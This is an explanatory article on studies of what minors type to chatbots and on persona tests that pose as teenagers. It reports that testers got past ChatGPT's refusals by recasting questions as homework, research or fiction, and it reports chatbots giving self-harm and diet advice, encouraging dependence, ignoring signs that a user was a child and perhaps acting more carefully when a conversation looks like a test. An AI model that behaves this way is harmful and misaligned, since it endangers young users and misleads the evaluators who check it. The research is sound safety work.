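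In July 2026, Maheux and colleagues published the largest study of what minors type to chatbots. An ethics board waived consent for it. The study covers 3,363 American users of Aura's monitoring app between January and September 2025. The researchers kept only text typed into 88 apps whose main purpose is chatting with an AI.

Keystrokes don't show clearly where one conversation ends and the next begins, so the researchers counted "user-app-days" instead, each consisting of everything one person types into one app on one day. A girl who uses ChatGPT and Character.AI on Monday adds two user-app-days. The study covers 42,355 of them, spread very unevenly across users. Half of the users typed to a chatbot on four days or fewer in nine months, while one did so on 247 days. The median user-app-day contained six messages, and the longest contained 2,865.

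The researchers read samples of the text and drew up 11 themes, partly from categories that Common Sense Media had used in a survey. They added violence because it came up so often in the samples. A language model from OpenAI then labelled each user's text from each app, day by day, with every theme that applied.

To check the model, two people labelled 360 user-app-days between them and settled their disagreements. On the 40 that both had labelled, they gave the same answer to 96% of the yes-or-no questions about themes. This figure overstates their reliability, because most themes are absent on most days and even careless coders would often agree on that. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged a respectable 0.70. The model's F1 score against the settled labels averaged 0.81 across the themes, where 1 would mean that it found every label the people had given and added no others.

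The check is least informative about rare themes. Support with anger or frustration appears on 1.5% of user-app-days, so a random sample of 360 would contain about five examples, too few to measure how often the model gets this theme wrong.

### Shares of days and shares of users

The main results are quite different depending on whether one counts days or people. The last column of the table divides the number of user-app-days with a theme by the number of users who had at least one such day.

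| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users | User-app-days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework or information | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
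| Practice for real social situations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Support with anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |

Sexual role-play occurs on more than twice as many days as friend-like conversation, but about 50% more users have friend-like conversations. Many minors occasionally chat with a bot as a friend, while a smaller group returns to sexual role-play repeatedly. The share of users is more useful to a parent who wonders what a typical young user does, though the number of days may matter more to a company deciding where to put its safety staff.

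Neither column gives a share of all minors, because the study left out everyone who didn't use a chatbot app. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,072 of the 6,488 minors monitored by Aura (32%) used AI apps between September 2024 and April 2025. The share ranged from 9% of children aged 8 and 9 to 50% of those aged 15 to 17. If 16% of such users engage in sexual role-play, they make up about 5% of the monitored minors. This figure is rough because the two studies cover different months and lists of apps.

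The median recorded chatbot use among these users was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, although the measure mainly captures typing and so misses much of the time spent reading replies. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day.

Researchers can also use the keystrokes to check survey results. In the Pew survey, 12% of all teenagers reported using a chatbot for emotional support or advice, or about 19% of teenage chatbot users. In Aura's data, 12% of users sought support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness. The two measures differ, partly because Pew's included advice. Maheux and colleagues suggest another reason they found so little explicit help-seeking. Some young people may cope with distress through role-play, which the study's coding would not count as support.

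### What counted as violence?

The violence theme covers any message that explicitly describes, communicates or inflicts violence, including in fiction. One of the paper's invented examples is a line of role-play in which a character blocks a punch. A superhero's fight and a threat against a classmate would get the same label. A single instance is enough to label a whole user-app-day.

That rule makes one of the study's findings harder to interpret. Days with violence contained more words than days with any other theme, which Maheux and colleagues take as a sign of greater engagement. They may be right, but a child who types two thousand words has many more chances to mention a punch than one who types twenty, so the rule would produce some of this pattern even if children found violence no more engaging than other themes.

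The category includes more than cartoon fights. While coding, the researchers saw a good deal of explicit violent sexual role-play, enough that they wrote examples of it for the paper's appendix. They also say chatbots may have started or escalated some of the violence, but keystrokes alone are not enough to determine whether they did.

### Younger users and companion apps

At ages 16 and 17, 80% of user-app-days involved using the chatbot as a tool, 6 to 8% involved violence, and 2 to 8% involved sexual or romantic role-play. Among users under 12, 47 to 53% involved tool use, 15 to 24% involved violence, and 11 to 19% involved sexual role-play.

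This comparison leaves out the ages in between. Subtracting both groups from the totals leaves users aged 12 to 15, plus some with no recorded age. Violence appears in roughly 17% of this group's user-app-days and sexual role-play in roughly 18%. Users in their early teens therefore look much like the under-12s, and the decline comes later.

The figures for the youngest users also rest on little data. Only 98 users had a recorded age under 10, and together they produced 765 user-app-days. The busiest user in the study, whose age the paper doesn't give, produced 364, so one equally active child could account for almost half of the group's data.

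Some of the recorded ages are plainly wrong. Besides the eight one-year-olds, Maheux and colleagues list five users aged 5, and they suspect that parents mistyped some birth dates. Less obvious errors would go unnoticed. If a parent entered the wrong year and made a 15-year-old appear to be 11, her chats would count as a child's.

Users went to companion apps, such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI, mostly for role-play, some of it sexual or violent. They used ChatGPT mainly as a tool, but it had so many users that it appears under every theme. More than 250 of them talked to it about sadness, anxiety or loneliness, well over half of the 417 who talked to any app about such feelings. More than 450 talked to it as a friend. Rules that applied only to companion apps would miss most of these minors.

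### What the keyboard missed

Aura's keyboard missed the chatbot's replies, spoken conversations, and chats in a web browser or inside social apps such as Snapchat. A day with the keyboard switched off looks the same as a day without chatbot use. Minors probably switch it off more often for conversations they want to hide, as Maheux and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also had no information on the minors' health or behaviour, so they could not tell whether anyone came to harm.

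Two of the six authors who work for Aura own shares in the company. One of the three from the University of North Carolina has been a paid consultant and another an expert witness in litigation over social media. Aura charges parents $5 to $16 a month for monitoring, so it gains from worrying findings, just as a chatbot company gains from reassuring ones. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the paper gives due weight to the finding that most use is practical. But other researchers can request only the totals, so they cannot relabel the text to check whether they would call the same days violent.

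The company's press release on the study (Aura, 2026) was less careful than the paper. It said that 62% of kids use AI as a tool, but the correct figure is 83% of users; 62% is the share of user-app-days. It also said that 15% of "conversations" included violence. That wording treats a full day of a child's messages in an app as one violent conversation, even if two hundred messages were about algebra and only one was about a sword fight.

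Seven months earlier, Aura (2025) had reported that just over a third of chats turned violent, more than double the rate in the July paper. VICE described the figure as 37% of the *children* who used chatbots for companionship or role-play. The share of chats and the share of children are unlikely to both be 37%, so one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

### How data donation works

A donated chat log includes the chatbot's replies, which makes it much more useful for judging what the product did. The procedure varies, but it usually goes like this:

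1. The researchers recruit chatbot users and explain the risks. For minors, they also need parental permission and assent. In the YouthSafe study, Yu and colleagues spoke to a parent on Zoom and then met each teenager individually.
2. The participant asks the company for a copy of their data. ChatGPT has an export feature that produces an archive of the user's conversations, with dates and the model that replied. When an app had no working export, participants in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* saved their conversations as web pages.
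3. The participant hands over all of it or, as in the YouthSafe study, a selection. The 36 American undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uploaded their entire histories, for $10 each.
4. A program removes names, email addresses and other identifying details, either on the participant's own device or after the upload. A person may then check the text for anything the program missed.
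5. The researchers divide the conversations into units, such as a single message and its reply, and write rules for labelling them. People label everything, or label a sample and use it to test a language model that does the rest.

Protecting donors' privacy can prevent researchers from helping them. The undergraduate study kept no record of which student had supplied which log, so if a log had shown that a student was in danger, the researchers could not have contacted them.

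### How many minors have donated?

Published collections of chats donated by minors are tiny. For YouthSafe, Yu and colleagues interviewed 15 young people, 11 aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21. They collected 344 conversations from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Snapchat, Meta AI and Poe, averaging about 12 turns each.

The researchers labelled 23% of the individual exchanges unsafe. The largest categories were sexual and intimate boundary violations (398 exchanges), undue influence and manipulation (328), and self-harm, grooming and mental health risks (283). An exchange could belong to more than one category. The 23% can't be used to estimate how often teenagers in general meet unsafe replies, because the donors chose what to share, some were adults, and one keen role-player could account for much of the total.

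Yu's team also published the study in which parents and experts saw eight excerpts that researchers had chosen from 253 Character.AI logs. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated those logs, which the team describes as coming from a "pre-collected dataset". The logs are probably the Character.AI portion of the same 344 conversations. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, an earlier paper on the 344, reports that 15 people took part but only 11 supplied logs, which matches the number of donors in the Character.AI study. The descriptions of the data don't confirm the overlap, but a reader who adds the two collections together would count 597 logs from 26 people, when there may be only 344 logs from 11.

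Even so few logs show things that the Aura study could not. In one, a chatbot's character kept touching the user's character after a clear refusal and said he didn't care about consent. In another, the user wrote that they would scream for help, and the character asked whether they really thought that would stop him. Keyboard data would have included only the user's side. A researcher reading the line about screaming might have labelled it as role-play, or even as violence, with no sign that the chatbot had kept the scene going.

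Role-play in the logs is also hard to classify. Yu and colleagues' detector flagged a young person's banter with a chatbot playing a horror-film killer. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because the menace was part of the fiction, whereas Aura's definition includes fictional violence.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers removed conversations that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145. This made sense for a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but a similar filter applied to teenagers' chats could remove much of the sexual and violent role-play that worries parents. The transcripts also lack the instructions that set up each character, so when a character is cruel, readers can't tell whether a user had asked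 for a villain or the company's model produced the cruelty unprompted.

### What larger studies of adults have managed

Two 2026 studies show that donation can work on a much larger scale, at least with adults. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people between July 2025 and January 2026. Participants used their GDPR right to a copy of their data. Almost half lived in the United States, so the method also works outside Europe. The researchers paid $5 for a conversation history, plus small amounts for a survey and other files, and promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end.

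The conversations went back to December 2022, so Karnam and colleagues could follow the same people through several versions of ChatGPT. They found that the share of conversations in which a user took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. ChatGPT also presented itself in human terms in 47% of its messages, about twice the rate at which users treated it that way. Researchers need both sides of the conversation to measure these things. The same analysis of teenagers' logs could show how often the chatbot, rather than the child, introduced sex or violence.

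These adults were unusually active users. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, whereas half of the minors in the Aura study appeared on four days or fewer.

For *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the conversations reached the researchers. This would be a sensible default for studies of teenagers too, although other identifying details may remain in the text.

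Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations into the categories OpenAI uses in its reports, then used a second program to group them without fixed categories. The second method turned up subjects hidden by OpenAI's broad labels, including health questions in India and Brazil and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Outsiders can't regroup conversations this way if they have only a company's published totals. With a large set of teenagers' logs, they could use the same method to check whether a company's categories hide conversations about self-harm.

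The sample was limited. Everyone in it did paid online work through the platform Clickworker, two thirds were men, and the youngest age group was 18 to 25. Karnam and colleagues also recruited only adults.

### School logs and WildChat

Schools can supply minors' chats without asking each pupil to export them. *Thematic and Task-Based Categorization of K-12 GenAI Usages with Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (2025) uses logs from several schools whose pupils accessed ChatGPT through classroom software between August 2024 and June 2025. The logs contain both sides of each conversation but don't show which conversations came from the same pupil, so ten worrying conversations could come from ten pupils or from one. The pupils used the software almost entirely during school hours, and few teenagers would choose to talk about a boyfriend or a suicide attempt through a tool their teacher had set up.

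WildChat is a much larger public dataset. Its creators gave people free access to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that runs from April 2023 to July 2025. Karnam and colleagues counted 4.7 million conversations in that version, from 2.6 million users. Each conversation comes with its full text, the time, the language, the user's country and labels from moderation software.

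The details that Ma and colleagues list do not include the user's age. A researcher could search for phrases such as "my mum" or "year 9 homework", but the results would include teachers, parents and adults writing stories about school, and would miss any 14-year-old who asked a question without using such phrases. Without knowing which users are minors, nobody can count their risky conversations or work out what share of the total these make up.

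WildChat would not be a good source on harm even if it included a reliable age for every user. About 95% of its users have only one conversation, so it can't show a teenager growing more attached to a chatbot or more desperate over several weeks. People who know that researchers are collecting their words may keep their worst secrets to themselves. The version released as "non-toxic" also leaves out conversations that the moderation software flagged, which probably include some of those that matter most for child safety.

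| Source | People | Material | Includes replies? | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheux and colleagues, Aura keystrokes | 3,363 minors | 42,355 user-app-days | No | Birth year entered by a parent |
| Yu and colleagues, YouthSafe | 15 people interviewed | 344 conversations | Yes | 13 to 21 |
| Yu and colleagues, Character.AI | 11 people, probably among the same 15 | 253 logs | Yes | 13 to 21 |
| *Thematic and Task-Based Categorization* | Pupils at several schools | ChatGPT logs from August 2024 to June 2025 | Yes | School age, not linked to individual chats |
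| Karnam and colleagues | 300 adults | 138,231 conversations | Yes | Self-reported |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 adults | 202,590 conversations | Yes | Self-reported |
| WildChat | About 2.6 million users | 4.7 million conversations | Yes | Unknown |

Outside researchers still lack full chat logs from several hundred minors whose ages they have checked. Recruiting the minors would be slow but possible. If each teenager needed an hour on Zoom and a parent's permission, 300 sessions would take one researcher about eight weeks. Screening the logs for signs of danger would be much harder. Karnam's 300 adults supplied an average of 461 conversations each. A team that received as many from teenagers could not read them all within a few days, so it would have to rely on screening software.

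## What do tests with pretend teenagers show?

In a persona test, an adult or a program poses as a minor, writes to a chatbot and records its replies. No minors take part, so the test doesn't require a parent's permission. It also avoids exposing children to dangerous answers or having researchers read private logs. A small team can run such a test in a few weeks, repeat it after an update, and put the same questions to several chatbots.

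The tester has to make choices that real teenagers make for themselves. A tester posing as a teenager might ask how to skip meals without her mother noticing. She can send the question from an account registered to a 13-year-old, from an adult's account, or through an API, which lets software send messages straight to the model without a teenager's account. She can write like a worried child or like a textbook, and she can ask at once or after an hour of chat. If the chatbot refuses, she can give up or claim that the question is for a school project. Then somebody has to decide whether a reply that contains both a hotline number and a diet plan is harmful. Any of these choices can change the failure rate, so the rate depends on the test's design as well as the chatbot.

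### From 53% to 41% to 82%

The best-known tests come from an advocacy group in Washington and London that campaigns against harmful content online. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) combined two of them. Researchers first opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and talked to the chatbot for up to two hours about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, guided by 20 prepared prompts for each character. One "girl" received advice on cutting herself "safely" within two minutes, and a suicide plan came after 65, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*

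The researchers then repeated their prompts on a larger scale and judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reported in its headline that the AI gave the pretend teenager harmful advice "half the time". But the 1,200 responses came through the API, so they don't show how ChatGPT treated an account identified as a 13-year-old's. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers often got around the refusal by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend, according to KSL NewsRadio's *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025). OpenAI did not address the findings directly but said it was working on better ways to detect distress.

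In October 2026 the group, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested real teenage accounts. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a blog about chatbot failures, describes the test. Researchers opened four free ChatGPT accounts, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, each registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. They asked each account the same 30 questions, each in a new conversation. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Some of the harmful answers included crisis resources alongside the dangerous information.

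The researchers then returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, recasting the question as homework, research or fiction. This produced harmful answers in 49 of the 71 cases (about 69%), bringing the total to 98 out of 120 (82%). The true figure could be a little higher, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe.

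The test has 120 results but only 30 different questions, so it is less informative than 120 different questions would be. The fall from 53% to 41% isn't good evidence that ChatGPT improved, because the group had switched from the API to teenage accounts and OpenAI had replaced the model.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the October findings and objected that the group did not apply its method consistently across AI products. That objection matters for ranking companies, but it doesn't change what ChatGPT wrote. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) describes a separate test of ten chatbots that the group ran with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks, and eight of the chatbots helped them.

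### Was ChatGPT for Teens safer?

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, adds settings, instructions and filters to teenagers' accounts but runs on the same model as the adult version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT that July, so it could send the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

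Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT offered help in its replies to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
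| Offered any resource (hotline, professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and may be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, particularly for depression, where it went from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT also asked questions less often. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained one, often to check whether the user was safe at that moment, compared with 13% afterwards. More referrals would not always be better, though. The psychiatrists thought none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them.

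The tests ran one after the other, so a change to the underlying model could have caused any of these differences, as the institute acknowledges. The institute also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed.

The institute found almost no change in ChatGPT's friendliness. OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not imply that it had feelings, but when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it gave the same reply as in July: "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

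Two groups tested the same product within weeks of each other and criticized it for quite different reasons. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not supply self-harm methods or restrictive diets, and gave it a failing grade mainly for not directing enough teenagers to help. The Center for Countering Digital Harm found dangerous information in 41% of first answers. The groups used different prompts and different definitions of failure, and the center's questions may have been harder to answer safely. Each group would have to score the other's transcripts to find out.

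Both groups have a stake in the subject. The centre campaigns for regulation, and its research has helped Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). If anything, that funding makes its harsh verdict more credible.

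### Did the alerts reach parents?

The institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts to find out what triggers OpenAI's alerts to parents. They linked each one to a parent's account and played four characters in crisis. "Elise", 16, described making herself vomit up to twice a day and hiding it from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

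Alerts did arrive for two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. One account triggered two alerts in July and August, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other triggered two after the launch, each within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that the system seems to respond to a history of worrying messages, not to how serious any single message is.

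OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the testing might have finished before then. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not, but it stood by its conclusion.

The October test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm helps settle this, because its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts. The British and Irish parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so alerts don't require weeks of history everywhere. The American and Canadian parents received nothing in the five days after testing ended, so the three-hour delay cannot be the whole explanation. The institute's accounts were all in the San Francisco area, which would fit a difference between countries, but four accounts are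 too few to establish one.

Newsroom America repeats the centre's statement that ChatGPT failed to alert parents "in almost all cases." Brinsa reports that two of the four parents got at least one alert. Both can be right if the centre counted conversations, since ChatGPT sent only three alerts across 120 tests. But the share of parents warned is more useful, because a parent who has already had one warning may not need another for each new conversation.

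### When a program plays the teenager

Because people can write only so many messages, *SAFE-Teen*, a study by Stanford University and Vals AI, used a language model to play the teenager in all 32,555 conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers turned these into 983 versions in which the simulated teenager behaved differently at a particular moment. For example, when a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy of the conversation and refused in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's answer.

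Emotional pressure made chatbots less safe. When the pretend teenager pushed back against a limit, failure rates rose by about 12 percentage points both for helping with substance misuse and for giving a mental health diagnosis. The researchers also ran every scenario with and without an instruction that told the chatbot the user was 13 to 17 and asked it to put safety first. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the rate for emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Even with it, chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs came up.

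The share of conversations that went wrong must be lower than 43.3%, because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in *any* version of that scenario. Each scenario had about nine versions. If every version had an independent 6% chance of failure, about 43% of scenarios would contain at least one failure. The real versions share much of their text, so they aren't independent, and the true rate per conversation is probably well above 6%.

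Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the replies. It agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. The researchers had only 58 judgements to compare on the harder question of whether a reply was good enough, and agreement on those was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

### Why a failure rate is not a prevalence

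A parent who reads that 82% of tests ended in a harmful answer may conclude that ChatGPT usually harms teenagers. To get from a test to real life, one has to know how often teenagers ask such questions:

share of conversations with a harmful reply = share that contain such a question × share of those that get a harmful reply

Testers measure only the last term. The table applies the centre's two results to 100,000 conversations between teenagers and chatbots, using three invented values for the missing number.

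| Share of conversations with such a question | Harmful replies if everyone stops after the first answer (41%) | Harmful replies if everyone persists as the testers did (82%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 20 | About 40 |
| 0.5% | About 205 | About 410 |
| 5% | About 2,050 | About 4,100 |

The unknown share changes the estimate a hundredfold, far more than persistence, which doubles it. Few teenagers probably spend 20 minutes arguing with a chatbot that has refused them. If 5% of those who got a safe first answer did so, the overall failure rate would be about 43%, close to the rate for first answers alone.

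The share of answers judged harmful also depends on the mix of subjects. The centre's researchers judged half of the first answers on eating disorders harmful, compared with about 36% of those on the other two subjects. They gave each subject equal weight, but real teenagers may ask about some more than others.

These weights can come only from real logs. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate can't replace them because it covers only suicidal planning or intent, and it counts users of all ages rather than teenagers' conversations. Without logs, a persona test can still show that a safeguard can fail and whether an update made responses to the same prompts safer. Even a rare failure matters in a product with more than a billion weekly users.

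### Can a language model imitate a teenager?

There is little evidence so far on how realistic pretend teenagers are. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians rated conversations from two candidate simulators. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra, whose teenager was rated "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five. The clinicians knew that the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked them.

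Clinicians can spot a sentence that no fifteen-year-old would write, but they mostly know how teenagers talk to clinicians. Many suicidal teenagers never see a clinician, and those who do may write differently to a chatbot. Cha and colleagues warn that the artificial prompts in many safety tests read as if an adult wrote them to outwit the chatbot.

Simulated conversations can misrepresent how teenagers use chatbots even if every message is believable. A simulated teenager might disclose too soon, stay on topic too consistently or give up too easily. Minors in the Aura study typically typed only a few messages into an app per day, whereas simulated conversations in *SAFE-Teen* could run to 20 exchanges. But one minor typed thousands in a day, and *SAFE-Teen* cannot show how well safeguards hold up after that many messages or after months of use. This matters because Common Sense Media's *AI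 Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots that handled brief exchanges well did much worse in longer ones.

### Does the chatbot know it is a test?

Language models can sometimes recognize a test. A new account that asks 30 questions about suicide, drugs and vomiting, each in a fresh conversation, doesn't look like an ordinary teenager's. If the chatbot is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. The company's filters could also treat the tester as someone trying to break the rules, which might have the same effect.

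None of the tests described here set out to measure this. Researchers could send the same question from an account with no history and from one with weeks of chats about homework, football and gossip, then compare the replies. Suspicion could explain a difference, but so could the chatbot's greater knowledge of the second user. Researchers could also look for remarks about testing in the text that some models produce before they answer. *SAFE-Teen* used this text to check whether chatbots noticed danger, though it can leave out part of what led to a reply.

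### Is it wrong to deceive a chatbot?

Testers who pose as teenagers are deceiving a chatbot rather than a person, so the usual objections to deceiving research participants hardly apply. But when a tester poses as a suicidal girl, the conversation may take up the time of OpenAI's human reviewers and keep a real girl waiting. Testers should hold only as many of these conversations as they need and tell the company afterwards.

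Terms of use commonly require users to register with accurate details and forbid them to bypass safety measures, so researchers who pose as teenagers may break both rules. The company can close their accounts and could threaten to sue, which gives it some power over who tests its product. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks companies to give independent evaluators access before and after release. Testing with permission would remove the legal risk, but a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently.

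### Checking the tests against real chats

To check whether simulated teenagers behave like real ones, researchers would need a large set of minors' full logs, which outsiders still lack. They could then compare how real and simulated teenagers open a conversation, how soon they mention danger, and how often they refuse help or push back. Other teenagers could also try to tell the two apart. Because reading a classmate's distress would raise the privacy problem again, they should see only harmless or carefully rewritten passages.

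The most important comparison is how often the chatbot fails in real and simulated conversations. Researchers could match real conversations with simulated ones on the same subject and have the same clinicians judge both sets without knowing which were real. If the chatbot fails in 40% of simulated conversations but 10% of real ones, the simulator can't be used to estimate how often failures really happen. It might still rank chatbots correctly, which would be enough for a parent choosing between two.

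The matched conversations have to involve the same version of the chatbot, but donated logs are often months old. Researchers can replay a real teenager's messages to a newer model, but only up to the first reply that differs in substance. If the old chatbot gave a girl a diet and the new one asks whether she has fainted, her next message doesn't answer the new reply. Replaying her messages also sends them to a company again, so the consent form would have to cover this use.

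## Whose conversations are missing or mislabelled?

Researchers can draw wrong conclusions about minors even from a large set of real chat logs. The company that holds the logs may not know which of its users are minors, and outsiders see only the chats of minors who were able and willing to take part in a study.

### How does a company know who is a minor?

The simplest kind of age assurance is to ask for a birth date, which a twelve-year-old can get past by typing an earlier year. An identity check is harder to evade. The user typically photographs their face and a passport or driving licence, and a checking service compares the two. But some people have no documents, and others won't share them just to use a chatbot. Age prediction requires no action from the user, because software estimates age from how a person behaves, writes, looks or sounds, but nobody may notice when the estimate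 is wrong.

OpenAI uses all three. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the hours when the user is usually active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI can move an account into ChatGPT for Teens even if the user gave an adult's birth date, and it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident. An adult placed there by mistake can leave by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

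This system is better at correcting the mistake of treating an adult as a teenager than the mistake of treating a teenager as an adult. An adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to prove her age, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some users see the check as an invasion of privacy. A 15-year-old whom OpenAI treats as an adult may prefer not to report the mistake.

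OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is not perfect but gives no error rates. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested accounts registered to 19-year-olds, none moved into the teenage version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Adult testers may not use ChatGPT at the hours a teenager would, so the system might classify real teenagers differently.

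### When a third of the "minors" are adults

Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a minor's | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| All accounts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Adults own 45 of the 125 flagged accounts, or 36%. As in the detection of suicidal messages, the main problem is false alarms from the larger group, so catching more minors barely lowers this share. If the predictor caught 88% of minors, as the Wall Street Journal's figure implies, adults would still own 34% of the flagged accounts.

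The wrong labels also distort any measure of harm. If 20% of the minors and 5% of the adults have risky chats, the rate among flagged accounts is about 15%, roughly a quarter below the true rate for minors.

This calculation assumes that the predictor is equally good at identifying minors with and without risky chats. But OpenAI's model uses the topics people discuss, and a 16-year-old who talks about sex and alcohol may be classified as an adult. Suppose the predictor identifies only 10 of the 20 minors with risky chats, but 70 of the other 80. It still identifies 80% of minors overall, but the rate among flagged accounts falls to about 10%, half the true figure. The rate could instead be too high if role-play or distress makes an account look young.

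A predictor that relies only on what people write is especially prone to this problem. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that works without account details or facial images. The system returns a confidence score and evidence from the dialogue, so a researcher could at least check whether the label was based on a risky topic.

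OpenAI's age predictions can also change over time. If risky chats among "teenagers" rise from one quarter to the next, the cause may be an updated predictor that put different people in the group. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists three routes into the teenage version: age information on the account, a verified age and a prediction. Separate figures for each route would help readers tell a change in behaviour from a change in labels.

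### Could chatbots tell that they were talking to a child?

A child's messages often reveal her age, even if she gave a false birth date. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity detected users' ages from their messages, and how they responded. In 1,050 experiments, software posed as children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, and as teenagers and adults for comparison. Some of the children's messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year. Others only hinted at it through a sum, a television programme or a game, with spelling typical of the child's age. The software then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and finally requested a poem about dogs to check whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

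When a pretend child disclosed her age, the chatbots identified her as under 13 in 93% of tests with a single disclosure and 99% of those in longer chats. When she gave only hints, they did so in 19% of tests after one hint and 42% after six. The chatbots did not block the user in any of the 720 experiments with a pretend child, although the companies set a minimum age of 13. In two experiments the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around. In another, ChatGPT calculated from a 2020 birth date that the user was 5, then insisted that she was 16.

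Figueira and colleagues suspect the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because they were more likely to guess an age when the user seemed older. Another explanation is that the hints were weak. A request for a fact about single-celled organisms could come from an 11-year-old or a 14-year-old. After a single hint, the chatbots placed only 3% of the 11-year-olds under 13, compared with 50% of the 5-year-olds. A chatbot that guessed 25 for everybody would also score perfectly on adults without inferring anyone's age.

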